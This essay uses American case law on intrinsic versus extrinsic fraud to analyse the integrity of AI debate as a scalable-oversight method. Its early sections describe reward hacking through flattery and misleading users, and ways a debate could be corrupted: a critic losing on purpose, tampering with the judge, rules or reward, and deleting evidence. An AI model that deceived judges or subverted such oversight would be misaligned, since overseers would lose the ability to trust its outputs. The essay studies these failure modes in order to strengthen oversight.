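# Extrinsic Fraud and the Integrity of AI Debate Oversight

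## How courts and AI debate rely on a fair contest

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Two systems argue about a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers can use the verdict to train the systems or to check a particular piece of their work.

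A court trial works in much the same way, with two lawyers who know the case arguing it before a judge or jury who do not. Courts have a long record of how such contests go wrong. American courts came to treat lying during a trial, which they call intrinsic fraud, differently from corrupting the trial itself, which they call extrinsic fraud. If this distinction also holds in AI debate, it would help separate the dishonesty that a debate can deal with by itself from the dishonesty that people must prevent by other means.

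### Work that nobody can check directly

Most AI training depends on a person who can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, sorted tasks by how much they require of that person. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person could not do the task but can recognise success when they see it (the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip). For the hardest tasks, a person can do neither, because the work is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

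Researchers call the problem of supervising this last sort of work scalable oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe it as developing human feedback that still works on systems more capable than humans. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour developers want when they cannot efficiently judge the behaviour they get. Some of the tasks are quite ordinary but have no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from Google DeepMind, mention summaries of very long documents, records of what a coding agent did, open-ended research, and questions that depend on value judgments.

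Reward matters so much here because it determines which answers reinforcement learning makes more likely. A model produces an answer, a scoring process gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The algorithm has access only to the score, not to the truth, so if the scorer favors long and confident answers, the model will drift towards them whether or not they are correct.

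This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting errors in how the scorer assigns it, without doing the intended task. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that faulty scoring tends to over-reward. They also point out that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores, which is the situation scalable oversight addresses.

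### The debate game

Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing errors. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

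In their example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

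The two debaters follow one line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to settle, without discussing the beaches in Bali or the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments as a tree and a single debate as one path through it. They compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move was good but can count the score after two masters finish playing. How much one path reveals about the whole tree depends on how well both sides play, so if one master loses on purpose, the novice cannot use the score to judge the opening move.

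The proposal rests on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper says that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, and some further assumptions about the setup hold, a debater who lies should expect the opponent to expose the lie and win, so honesty becomes the better strategy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a way to measure whether a particular set of rules really does favour honesty. Suppose an agent argues for the true answer and the judge ends up believing it with probability 0.8. Suppose that the agent argues for the false answer instead, and the judge believes that with probability 0.6. Their measure, the agent score difference, is the gap between the logarithms:

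log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

A positive number means that the agent does better by telling the truth than by lying. A corrupt judge who had decided in advance to side with the agent would believe it equally whether it lied or told the truth, so the difference would be zero however skilled the opponent was.

A debate's protocol, or set of rules, determines how a verdict turns into reward. Kenton and colleagues use an uneven protocol in which a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic then attacks it. A weaker model judges each debate eight times, and the proposer's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking rules on length and format, each side's reward depends only on these votes.

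### Training a model and checking an answer

The 2018 proposal mainly uses debate to train a model, not to test its answer each time a user asks a question. Once training is over, Irving and colleagues write, "it suffices to stop after step 2", where the model has answered and no opponent has responded. The hope is that a model trained with an opponent will keep answering honestly without one. Debate can also serve as a check while the model is in use, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish the two purposes. A training method should make honesty the model's best policy, while a check should catch the model when it says something false or does something bad.

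When debate is used to check code before release, one corrupted verdict lets one faulty piece of code through. In training, the verdict is used as a reward, which changes the model, including how it answers questions that no one debated. A single bad verdict among thousands probably has little effect, but if a trick corrupts verdicts reliably, the training algorithm reinforces it every time it succeeds.

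### The forged receipt and the paid juror

Suppose a shop sues a customer over an unpaid bill, and the customer shows the jury a forged receipt. The shop's lawyer sees the receipt too, and can ask for bank records, call a handwriting expert, or point out that the shop was closed on the date of the supposed payment. Now suppose the receipt is genuine, but the shop has paid a juror to ignore it. Even if the customer's lawyer proves that the receipt is real, that juror will vote for the shop.

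The forged receipt is intrinsic fraud, which is deceit about the matters the court is trying. Extrinsic fraud is deceit outside those matters that keeps a party from getting a real contest. The standard American statement of this distinction is Justice Miller's opinion for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Throckmorton* (1878). His examples of extrinsic fraud include tricking an opponent into staying away from court and a lawyer secretly selling out his client. Federal courts usually treat bribery of a judge or juror, as in the case of the paid juror, as "fraud on the court", a narrow category for fraud that corrupts the court's own working. For a comparison with AI debate, the paid juror belongs with the treacherous lawyer because in both cases the argument in the courtroom no longer decides the outcome.

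The label matters because judgments are hard to undo. A losing party can appeal or ask for a new trial within the same case. Once these routes are closed, the judgment is final, and the same parties cannot fight over the same claim again. Lawyers call this rule *res judicata*, "a thing adjudicated". Miller traced it to two old maxims, that the public has an interest in lawsuits ending and that nobody should have to face the same claim twice. Without such a rule, a judgment would be worth little to the winner, since the loser could always return with a fresh accusation.

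Courts will stick to this even when the fraud is beyond dispute. Judge Leahy considered such a case in *Roberto Facey, Sr. v. Esther Facey* (2021), a Maryland appeal. A man had signed a note promising his former wife $75,000. After she suffered two strokes, their daughter used a power of attorney to sue on the note in her mother's name, and obtained a judgment in 2011. The father challenged the judgment at a hearing that year, without questioning the power of attorney, and lost. Seven years later he returned with evidence that the power of attorney was forged. The trial court agreed that somebody had faked the signature with intent to defraud, but it left the judgment standing, and the appeal court upheld that decision. Maryland courts can freely revise a judgment for thirty days. After that, they can reopen it for fraud only if the fraud is extrinsic, and this fraud was not, because the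 father had already had his hearing.

The case is instructive because the evidence of forgery was in a document the daughter had attached to her original complaint. The power of attorney was dated October 2008, but the notary had written on it that his commission expired in January 2013. Maryland notaries serve four-year terms, so he could not have held that commission before January 2009. Anyone who read the document closely in 2011 and knew the length of a notary's term could have caught the forgery.

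Leahy drew on a line of decisions that goes back to *Pico v. Cohn*, an 1891 California case in which the court wrote of the losing party: "The trial is his opportunity for making the truth appear." A party therefore has to come to trial prepared for lies. This reasoning leads to what can be called the curability test. A wrong is curable if an honest opponent, with a fair chance to speak, could have exposed it before the verdict. Only the opportunity matters, so the forged receipt is curable even if the shop's lawyer missed it. The payment to the juror is not curable, because nothing the customer's lawyer says about the receipt can undo it.

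In AI debate, a made-up citation that the critic can see and answer is a lie inside the debate. Tampering with the judge, the opponent, the channel that carries the evidence, the rules or the reward is collateral corruption. Many real cases will be less obvious, and the curability test is the way to classify each of the lawsuits, experiments and incidents that follow.

The test is clearer than the case law behind it. Leahy quotes a Missouri court that in 1910 called the distinction "shadowy, uncertain, and somewhat arbitrary", and some courts reject it altogether. In AI debate, much of the difficulty is likely to be in deciding what counts as "a fair chance". A critic with fifty words to answer a proof of several hundred pages has a chance under the rules, but perhaps not in practice.

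### Legal argument in the research on debate

Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate, call adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy" and single out legal argument, in which experts explain details to judges or juries who know nothing about the field. They add that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

They also thought the differences were important. A lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas an AI debater picks its own answer and may pick the same one as its opponent, so the rules don't create a role that rewards fooling the judge. An AI debater also needs to find a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, while human competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any unanswered. And the judge may penalize a statement that the opponent has shown to be misleading, even if the original question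 stays open.

Letting debaters choose their sides freely would remove one common motive for fraud, the need to win a bad case, but later protocols often don't allow it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic gains when the judge rejects the proposer's solution, even if the solution is correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human and AI debaters, assigned one side the right answer and the other a wrong one to test whether judges could tell them apart. Some debaters under these protocols do have a bad case to win, so the analogy with lawyers is closer than intended in the 2018 paper.

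*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also directly compares AI debate with trials. It reviews the standard complaints about adversarial justice: the cleverer advocate wins, American prosecutors have more money and better access to police and laboratories than the defence, and lawyers hold evidence back to ambush an unprepared opponent. Some of these problems look fixable in AI debate, because the same model can argue both sides, which evens out skill, and long debates cost far less than long trials. The usual alternative to adversarial justice, a neutral magistrate who investigates the case alone, is less useful than it might seem, because it would require an AI system that already has a direct incentive to seek the truth, and debate is meant to create that incentive.

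These complaints mostly concern contests that are lopsided but still real. Ambush comes closest to extrinsic fraud, since it can leave an honest opponent no time to answer, but an equally matched opponent would not solve the problem of a bribed judge. AI research has drawn on other legal ideas. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals that borrow from agency law, a trustee's duty of loyalty and shareholder rights. No published work appears to apply the extrinsic-fraud rule to AI debate, so this comparison joins two literatures that have developed separately.

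## United States v. Throckmorton (1878): the line between two kinds of fraud

*United States v. Throckmorton* was a dispute over land in California and a document that a former owner may have faked. When the United States acquired California from Mexico, it promised by treaty to protect the property of people already living there. In 1851 Congress set up a board of three commissioners to determine which land was privately owned. Justice Stephen Field described the procedure in *United States v. Flint et al* (1876), the federal circuit court ruling that dismissed the Throckmorton suit along with two others. Anyone who claimed land under a Spanish or Mexican grant had to show the board their papers or forfeit the land. A government lawyer, known as the law agent, attended the hearings to protect the public's interest. The losing side could have the evidence heard again in the federal district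 court and then appeal to the Supreme Court.

W. A. Richardson brought his claim to the board in March 1852. He had been on the land since before 1838, and the Mexican records supported him, except that the governor's final grant was missing. According to the government, as Miller recounts it, Richardson went to Mexico that summer and got Manuel Micheltorena, a former governor of California, to sign a grant backdated to when he still had the power to make one. The government said Richardson then filed the grant with the board in January 1853, along with false statements from witnesses.

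The board confirmed his claim that December, and the district court did the same in February 1856. The Attorney General dropped a further appeal in 1857. Nineteen years later the government sued to cancel the confirmation. Richardson had died by then, and the defendants had bought the land.

The defendants relied on a demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. The Supreme Court agreed with them. Miller assumed the government's account was true and still let the confirmation stand, so the government never got the chance to prove in the new suit that the grant was a fake.

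Miller's main reason was that the government had already had its chance to challenge the grant. The surveyor general had reported that the final grant was missing from his office, so everyone involved had reason to examine it closely when one turned up. For four years, "the single question pending" was whether it was genuine. The government also lost because its complaint did not explain how anyone had discovered the fraud and did not show that the Attorney General had authorised the suit. Miller called the second defect "equally fatal".

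The complaint accused Howard, a defendant who had been the law agent before the board, of learning from another lawsuit that the grant was fraudulent and keeping quiet. Howard denied every charge under oath. Miller thought the accusation described only carelessness. The court could have reopened the case if the complaint had said that Richardson bribed Howard, or that Howard had betrayed the government from some other corrupt motive.

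The forged grant, the land and the wrong result would be the same whether the government's lawyer was careless or bribed. The only difference is whether the lawyer was trying to win. A bribed lawyer takes away the government's real chance to expose the forgery, rather than wasting it through carelessness. In AI debate, the bribed lawyer's counterpart is a critic that loses on purpose.

### The frauds on Miller's list

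Miller gives five examples of fraud that would justify reopening a judgment. In the dispute between the shop and its customer, the shop might keep the customer away from court. It might promise to settle, so that the customer stops preparing, and then take the judgment anyway. It might hide the lawsuit from the customer. A lawyer whom the customer never hired might claim to represent the customer and help the shop win. Or the customer's own lawyer might secretly sell out to the shop.

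Nobody answers the shop's claim if the customer is absent or the customer's lawyer is working for the shop. Miller wrote that in such cases there has "never been a real contest". He referred to "these and similar cases", so he did not mean the list to be complete.

Miller's list omits two obvious examples, suppressed witnesses and bribed jurors. In his ruling two years earlier, Field would have allowed relief if the winner had detained the other side's witnesses by force, bribed them to ignore a summons, or stolen the other side's evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the result of that ruling, but Miller did not repeat these examples. They reappeared in later decisions. In 1922 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated Miller's list in a patent case and added the litigant who "kidnaps his witnesses".

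Bribed jurors do not appear in Field's examples either. Miller comes nearest to mentioning them when he quotes an English judge of 1702, who would have considered a new trial if the jury had been "attainted", meaning convicted of giving a false verdict. Judge Brewer came closer in a Colorado case, *Newton v. Joslin* (1887), when he wrote that every court would disregard a judgment won by bribing the judge. The remark did not affect the outcome, because he found the evidence of bribery trifling. That evidence included a visit by the judge to one side's law office while the jury was out. Later federal courts treated juror bribery as part of a separate category, fraud on the court.

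Like his examples, Miller's definition does not literally cover a corrupted judge, which is one of the main dangers in AI debate. The cases he approved involved fraud "practiced directly upon the party" that stopped the party from presenting the whole case. The Seventh Circuit widened this only to the party's agents, lawyers and witnesses. A customer who faces a bribed juror can still present everything. Throckmorton's reasoning does cover a corrupted judge, because argument no longer decides such a trial. The curability test follows that reasoning and so goes further than Miller's wording.

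### Why a chance to answer is enough

The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. The purpose of a trial is to find out which side is telling the truth, so the trial is the place to expose lies.
2. A party who had a chance to expose a lie there has used up that chance, even if the lie succeeded.
3. If courts reopened judgments because of perjury or forgery, the losers of the second trial could make the same complaint, and litigation would never end.
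4. A party whom fraud kept out of a real contest never had the chance, so a court can hear the case again without giving anyone a second turn.

Field wrote that the law protects a party against an opponent's perjured witnesses and fabricated documents only through the trial itself, mainly by cross-examination and contrary evidence, and through the witnesses' fear of prosecution.

A party can easily count as having had a chance to contest an issue. Miller relied on a New York case in which the winner had staged a fake sale of salt so that a witness could testify to its market price. When the loser found out afterwards and asked for a new trial, Chancellor Kent refused, because the loser must have known, or ought to have known, that the price would come up. Miller also drew on a Massachusetts divorce case in which Chief Justice Shaw held that a judgment settles any matter "so in issue that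 it might have been tried", so a party who never raised such a matter is in the same position as one who raised it and lost.

Field applied the third step to his own court. If it cancelled the land confirmation because of forged papers, somebody might sue years later to undo that decision, on the ground that those judges had also seen forged papers. This explains why courts tolerate some unjust judgments, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the two kinds of fraud, because a loser could also claim that his lawyer took a bribe in the first trial, then in the second, and so on. The second step distinguishes them, because nobody has yet tried the bribery claim, while two tribunals have already examined Micheltorena's signature.

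Each part of the curability test comes from these cases, though none of the judges stated the test in this form. The test is whether an opponent *could* have exposed the wrong, because Kent and Shaw took missed opportunities into account. The opponent must be *honest* because Miller treated a bribed law agent differently from a careless one, and must have *a fair chance to speak* because Miller's other examples are of people who never got to court or had an impostor speak for them.

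The rule makes the opponent responsible for exposing lies, but it does not show that opponents usually succeed. If the government's complaint was accurate, a forged grant got past a board of commissioners, a district court and an Attorney General over four years. How often opponents expose lies is an empirical question, and the same is true in debate between AI systems. A debater could win most of the time with an invented citation that the opponent could in principle have exposed.

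### A witness paid to lie

The California Supreme Court's *Pico v. Cohn* (1891) contains the fullest defence of the rule, in a case where the rule was much harder to follow. The court accepted Pio Pico's account for the sake of argument. According to Pico, he was over eighty, spoke no English, and needed about $62,000 to save land in Los Angeles worth more than $200,000. B. Cohn lent him the money, and as security Pico signed a deed that looked like an outright sale. When Pico tried to repay the loan a month or two later, Cohn refused to return the land, saying he had bought it.

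The only other person at the negotiations was Pancho Johnson, Pico's interpreter and friend. Pico called him as a witness, and Johnson testified that Pico had sold the land. Pico won anyway, but the trial court ordered a second trial when he refused to pay Cohn a further $35,000. By then Johnson was dead and his testimony existed only as a transcript. Pico's lawyers suspected a bribe but found no proof. They put the transcript in evidence themselves, partly because they feared the judge would otherwise think they were hiding it. The judge, who had not presided over the first trial, believed Johnson's testimony and ruled against Pico.

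After his last appeal failed, Pico learned that Cohn had paid Johnson $2,000. On the morning of the testimony, Cohn had left the money with a third man, who was to hand it over if Johnson swore to a sale. Johnson collected it as soon as he had testified.

Pico's lawyers argued that this bribe was extrinsic fraud because it took place outside the courtroom and had never been examined at trial. The California Supreme Court disagreed. In its view, Cohn's fraud was the perjured evidence, and the bribe was "but an incident" of it. Witnesses seldom lie on purpose unless the side that benefits has corrupted them somehow, so an exception for bribed witnesses would have exempted most perjury cases from the rule. Johnson's truthfulness had also been at issue in the trial, and the bribe was just more evidence on that question.

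Field would have decided differently if Cohn had paid a witness to stay away rather than to lie, even if the payment and the dishonesty had been the same. The other side can hear a lying witness and contradict the claim, but keeping a witness away deprives it of testimony it needed to make its own case. The same difference separates a debater that misquotes a document from one that deletes the document before the critic can read it.

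The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic fraud does not depend on how serious the fraud is. A false promise to settle a small debt can be extrinsic, while perjury by a bribed witness is intrinsic even if it costs a man his fortune. The California Supreme Court called the wrong done by perjury "a most grievous one" and said that courts would gladly correct it if they could do so without "mischiefs far worse than the evil to be remedied".

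The patent case in the Seventh Circuit supports the same conclusion. Toledo Scale, which had lost, alleged that the patent's owner had secretly bought as many as it could of twenty older scales that might have shown the invention was not new. The judges considered hiding evidence less wicked than forging it, but they classed both as intrinsic fraud. Toledo could have found some of the older scales itself by asking in the town where their inventor worked. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this result in *Toledo Scale Co. v. Computing Scale Co.* (1923), requiring fraud that "really prevented the party complaining from making a full and fair defense".

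Pico had less of a chance to expose the fraud than Toledo did. His lawyers could attack Johnson's story, but by the second trial they could not question him, and Cohn had hidden the payment. The court thought Pico's lawyers had handled the transcript sensibly. It still treated the lie as one the trial could have corrected, because both sides had been free to argue whether Johnson's story was true.

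### Mrs Marshall's letter

Two months after the California judges confirmed their decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Holmes* (1891) gave some hope to people in Pico's position. Sarah Marshall, who lived in New York, had the right to the income from a plantation in Louisiana. David Mayer sued her and her tenants, saying he had supplied the tenants on credit. He offered evidence of a letter in which she supposedly allowed her agent to give up her prior claim on the tenants' crops. Mayer won $127.50, and by agreement that result also decided twenty-three other suits, worth about $3,089 in total. Marshall said she had never written the letter, had learned of this evidence only after the trial, and could not prove the forgery until it was too late to ask for a new trial.

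The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could move her suit to a federal court, and that a federal court could stop Mayer from collecting on the judgments if he had won them by fraud. It left the federal court to decide whether she had proved her case, and did not cancel the judgments itself. But Justice Harlan's opinion indicated that she could be entitled to relief if her story was true. He took his standard from the Court's decision in *Marine Insurance Company of Alexandria v. Hodgson* (1813), under which a court can step in when some fact makes it "against conscience to execute a judgment". The loser must have been unable to use that fact at the trial, or have been prevented from using it by fraud or accident, without being negligent.

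This is difficult to reconcile with Throckmorton. Marshall's complaint, like the government's in Throckmorton, was about a forged document in the evidence, so Miller's rule should have barred it. Yet Harlan, who had been on the Court in 1878, cited Throckmorton with apparent approval.

Marshall v. Holmes can be read narrowly, as a decision about which court could hear the suit, in which case Harlan's comments on fraud were not needed for the result. The two cases may also differ on their facts. The government's lawyers had Micheltorena's grant in front of them for four years, whereas Marshall, if she was telling the truth, did not know there was a letter to dispute. She may not have had a fair chance to dispute it, even though Mayer used it in open court.

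But if that is right, Pico should probably have won too, since he had looked hard for proof of the bribe and it was not his fault that he failed to find it. Miller cared whether the question had been before the court, while Harlan cared whether this particular loser could have answered it. The curability test fits either reading, depending on what counts as "a fair chance". In AI debate, the two readings give different results when a critic can see an invented citation but cannot look it up.

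Lower courts soon faced this conflict. In *Graver v. Faurot* (1896), an investor had sued two men for fraud. Both denied it under oath, and since he had no other evidence, he agreed to let the judge dismiss the case. Three years later, one man's bank failed, and its records showed that both had lied. The investor sued again, and Judge Jenkins heard the case in 1894. He was convinced that the men had cheated the investor, but wrote of *Throckmorton* and *Marshall*, "I do not see how both can stand". He ruled against the investor and left the conflict to the appeals court.

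The appeal court asked the Supreme Court for guidance. The Supreme Court declined because the appeal court had in effect sent up the whole case, when the law allowed it to send only a specific question. The appeal court then ruled for the investor, reasoning that the two men's lies had kept his case from ever reaching trial. It therefore treated perjury, the standard example of intrinsic fraud, as extrinsic. The Supreme Court has never settled which decision governs, and many courts later gave up the distinction between the two kinds of fraud.

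## Hazel-Atlas (1944) and after: why many courts gave up the line

In *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), a dispute over a patent on glass-making machinery, the U.S. Supreme Court could have chosen between Throckmorton and Marshall but did not. Justice Black's majority opinion cited both decisions and cancelled a twelve-year-old judgment because of fraud. It never used the words "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", and lawyers have disagreed ever since about which kind of fraud it was.

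### An article with the wrong name on it

In 1926 Hartford-Empire wanted a patent on "gob feeding", a way of pouring molten glass into moulds by machine, but the Patent Office was resisting. Some of Hartford's officials and lawyers wrote an article praising the method, to be published in a trade journal under the name of an expert with no apparent stake in it. The president of the Bottle Blowers' Association refused to sign, but William Clarke, the president of the Flint Glass Workers' Union, agreed. A union leader had no obvious reason to praise a machine that could replace his members, which presumably made his signature valuable. Hartford submitted the published article to the Patent Office and got its patent in 1928.

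Hartford then sued Hazel-Atlas for using the method without permission. The trial court ruled for Hazel-Atlas and did not mention the article, which was in the patent's file. On appeal to the Third Circuit, Hartford's lawyers, one of whom had helped prepare the article, drew the judges' attention to it. In May 1932 the court quoted it at length and ruled for Hartford.

Hazel sent an investigator to see Clarke in Toledo. Clarke insisted that he had spent seven weeks writing the article, but he would not sign a statement. The investigator did not know that a Hartford representative was also in town. That same day, Clarke gave Hartford an affidavit that he had "signed the article and released it for publication", which is not quite a claim to have written it. Hazel gave up, paid Hartford $1 million and took a licence.

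The day after the settlement, Hartford's representative went back to Toledo, and Clarke asked for $10,000. Clarke received $500 in cash within days and another $7,500 in Pittsburgh about a month later. The representative swore he could not remember where in Pittsburgh the second payment took place. Hartford said it had felt a moral obligation to pay and denied any earlier promise. The full story came out in 1941, when the government produced Hartford's letters and expense accounts at an antitrust trial.

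### Black's reasons

The Third Circuit refused to reopen its judgment. It said that Hazel had known about the fraud for years, that the article had not been the main basis for the 1932 decision, and that the time for changing the decision had passed. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

Black thought it impossible to measure how much the article had influenced the judges, and saw no need to try. Hartford had gone to considerable trouble to publish the article and had then won an appeal with it, so it could hardly call the article unimportant. Hartford also argued that the article was true. Black answered, "Truth needs no disguise." If Hartford had presented the article honestly, as a brief by its own staff, the judges could have weighed it accordingly.

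Justice Black doubted that Hazel could have done more to uncover the fraud, but said the judgment should be set aside even if Hazel had been careless. Patents affect the public, and he called deceiving a court "a wrong against the institutions set up to protect and safeguard the public". He reasoned that the integrity of the courts could not depend on how diligent a particular litigant had been.

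This is a large departure from Throckmorton, where the outcome depended on what the government's lawyers could have done. The remedy was also severe. Black restored the original judgment for Hazel, so Hartford lost its claim altogether rather than getting a new trial in which it could argue its case without the article.

### Which side of the line?

The article looks like intrinsic fraud because it was false evidence on a disputed issue, the merits of a patent. In *Invalidating a Judgment for Fraud ... and the Significance of Federal Rule 60(b)*, a survey from the early 1950s, the law student Wagner compared the article to perjury and thought the decision implied that at least some intrinsic fraud could undo a judgment.

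Justice Roberts, who dissented, called the fraud extrinsic. In a footnote he defended the distinction as "not technical but substantial", because it follows from the rule against trying the same matter twice. He wrote in the same footnote that faking a document is intrinsic fraud if the other side had an opportunity to investigate it, yet he spent much of his dissent showing that Hazel had that opportunity. He may have called the fraud extrinsic because nobody had put the authorship of the article in issue at the trial, but he did not explain.

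His account of what Hazel knew is damaging. Two Cincinnati lawyers, William and Edmund Wood, had defended another company against Hartford. Clarke admitted to William Wood that a Hartford man named Hatch had really written the article, and Hatch freely admitted it too. The Woods made sure Hatch attended their trial so they could call him as a witness if anyone relied on the article. They passed all this on to Hazel's lawyers, who discussed whether to attack the article and decided against it. One of them feared "a boomerang", since an attack might draw attention to the few statements in the article that were both relevant and true.

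After Hazel lost the appeal, its lawyers prepared affidavits for the Woods to sign, obtained five extensions of the deadline for requesting a rehearing, and then settled on terms that included a share of Hartford's royalties. By 1944 Hazel had recovered its $1 million and received more than $800,000 beyond that. Roberts suspected that Hazel had kept quiet because it preferred the settlement.

On these facts, the article falls in the same category as the forged receipt under the curability test. An appeals court does not hear new witnesses, so Hazel could not have proved the fraud during the appeal, but it could have raised the matter at trial or asked for a rehearing. In Black's account, which is more favorable to Hazel, the company had only hearsay and a witness who lied when asked. Even so, Hazel was in a much better position than Pio Pico had been. Hazel's lawyers had the names of people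 who could prove the fraud, whereas Pico's lawyers suspected a bribe but could find no proof. Yet Hazel won and Pico lost, which is the opposite of what should have happened if curability alone decided these cases.

Black seems to have cared that lawyers took part in the deception and that its target was a court. Both facts bear on how badly the fraud damaged trust in courts, which is a separate question from the one Miller asked in 1878. Neither affects whether an opponent could have answered the article.

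### A judge paid through his cousin

A second case from the same appeals court involved a fraud clearly distinct from bad evidence. Universal Oil Products owned patents on making gasoline from petroleum. In 1935 it won a test case against Root Refining, in an opinion by Judge J. Warren Davis. Six years later prosecutors tried Davis and a lawyer named Morgan Kaufman for obstructing justice. The jury could not agree, but the evidence suggested that Kaufman had bribed Davis to rule for Universal.

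The appeals court appointed an investigator and then cancelled the judgment. When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Universal Oil Products Co. v. Root Refining Co.* (1946), the only issue was who should pay for the investigation. Justice Frankfurter wrote that a federal court's power to investigate whether a judgment was obtained by fraud was "beyond question", but that no court could take a judgment away from the winner "without a proper hearing". The investigator had read grand jury records and chosen which documents Universal's lawyers could see, so the appeals court started again with judges the Chief Justice had assigned.

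*Root Refining Co. v. Universal Oil Products Co.* (Soper, 1948) reports findings made after ten days of testimony. Universal already had an excellent team of patent lawyers when it hired Kaufman, who knew nothing useful about patents and did no work on the case. The team left his name off the briefs. Universal still paid him $30,000, more than it paid one of the lawyers who had helped write them.

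The first $25,000 reached Kaufman on 22 October 1935, the day after the Supreme Court declined to hear Root's appeal. Two days later, in Judge Davis's office, Kaufman met Davis's cousin for the first time and agreed to lend him $10,000. Davis was insolvent. The cousin paid interest on the loan to Davis, and Kaufman, who normally chased his debtors, showed no concern about the money until the government began investigating in 1939. Soper concluded that the loan was a front for paying Davis.

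Even a perfect argument about the chemistry from Root's lawyers would not have swayed a judge who was waiting to be paid. Soper did not ask whether the bribe had changed the result, although a second judge had also favoured Universal from the start and the third eventually joined them. He thought the bribery much worse than Hartford's article, cancelled the judgments, and ordered Universal's suits dismissed.

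Root, the wronged party, took no part in this. It had settled with Universal in 1939, held a licence under the patents, and did not want to reopen the case. The complaint came from lawyers for other oil companies, which Universal was suing, relying on Davis's opinion. The Justice Department later presented the evidence, and Soper said that a court's duty to examine its own judgments did not depend on the loser's cooperation.

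Earlier courts had not always acted even on this kind of fraud. In his Hazel-Atlas dissent, Roberts described *United States v. Mayer* (1914), in which a juror hid his bias against a criminal defendant, who could not have discovered it in time. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the trial judge had no power to set the conviction aside because the trial court's term had ended.

### The rules in American courts now

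The rule-makers for the federal courts tried to settle the matter in 1946. Until then, Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had given a losing party six months to ask the trial court for relief from mistakes and similar accidents, and did not mention fraud. The revised rule added fraud of both kinds. In its current wording, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*, it covers fraud "whether previously called intrinsic or extrinsic". A losing party in federal court now has three ways to attack a judgment for fraud:

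| Route | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Motion under Rule 60(b)(3) | Fraud of either kind, misrepresentation or misconduct by the opposing party | One year from the judgment |
| Separate lawsuit, which Rule 60(d)(1) preserves | Serious injustice, with no negligence by the loser | No fixed limit, but delay counts against the loser |
| Fraud on the court, under Rule 60(d)(3) | Corruption of the court's own working | None |

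During the first year, then, courts treat a forged receipt and a false promise to settle alike. Motions still rarely succeed. The law firm MoFo's newsletter, *Last Week in the Federal Circuit*, called it "a rare feat" when Cap Export, a furniture company, used Rule 60(b)(3) to overturn a patent judgment won by its rival Zinus. A Zinus executive had denied knowing of earlier beds like the patented one, but it emerged that he had signed an order for hundreds of them.

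After a year, the old argument returns as a dispute over what counts as "fraud on the court", which the rule does not define. The committee that drafted the rule gave Hazel-Atlas as an example, but this helped little because there was no agreement on what kind of fraud that case involved. Wagner asked why every fraud in a lawsuit is not a fraud on the court, and described two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1951 that court held that perjury was not a reason to reopen a ruling on a will, and cited Throckmorton. A year later, different judges of the same court held that perjury could undo a divorce, citing Hazel-Atlas without mentioning the earlier decision.

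Most federal courts have since defined fraud on the court narrowly. The Fourth Circuit explained why in *Great Coastal Express v. Teamsters* (1982): the legal system expects the parties to expose perjury and fabricated evidence at trial, but they cannot be expected to deal with a bribed judge or a juror someone has tampered with. This is Throckmorton's reasoning without the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". In *Reintjes Company v. Riley Stoker* (1995), a company claimed that its opponent's witnesses had planned their perjury together. It had found out about two years after the events, too late for Rule 60(b)(3), and the First Circuit held that perjury alone was not fraud on the court. Courts continue to reject claims of this kind. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a refusal to reopen a 2008 judgment about access to government records.

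The separate lawsuit is closer to the curability test. *The "Savings" Clause of Trial Rule 60(B)* (Weathers, 1988) lists its traditional elements, which include a good defence that fraud, accident or mistake prevented the loser from using, and no fault or negligence on the loser's part. In *United States v. Beggerly* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this kind of lawsuit to cases of "a grave miscarriage of justice". The Court gave Mrs Marshall's forged letter as an example, so *Marshall* still applies, at least in extreme cases.

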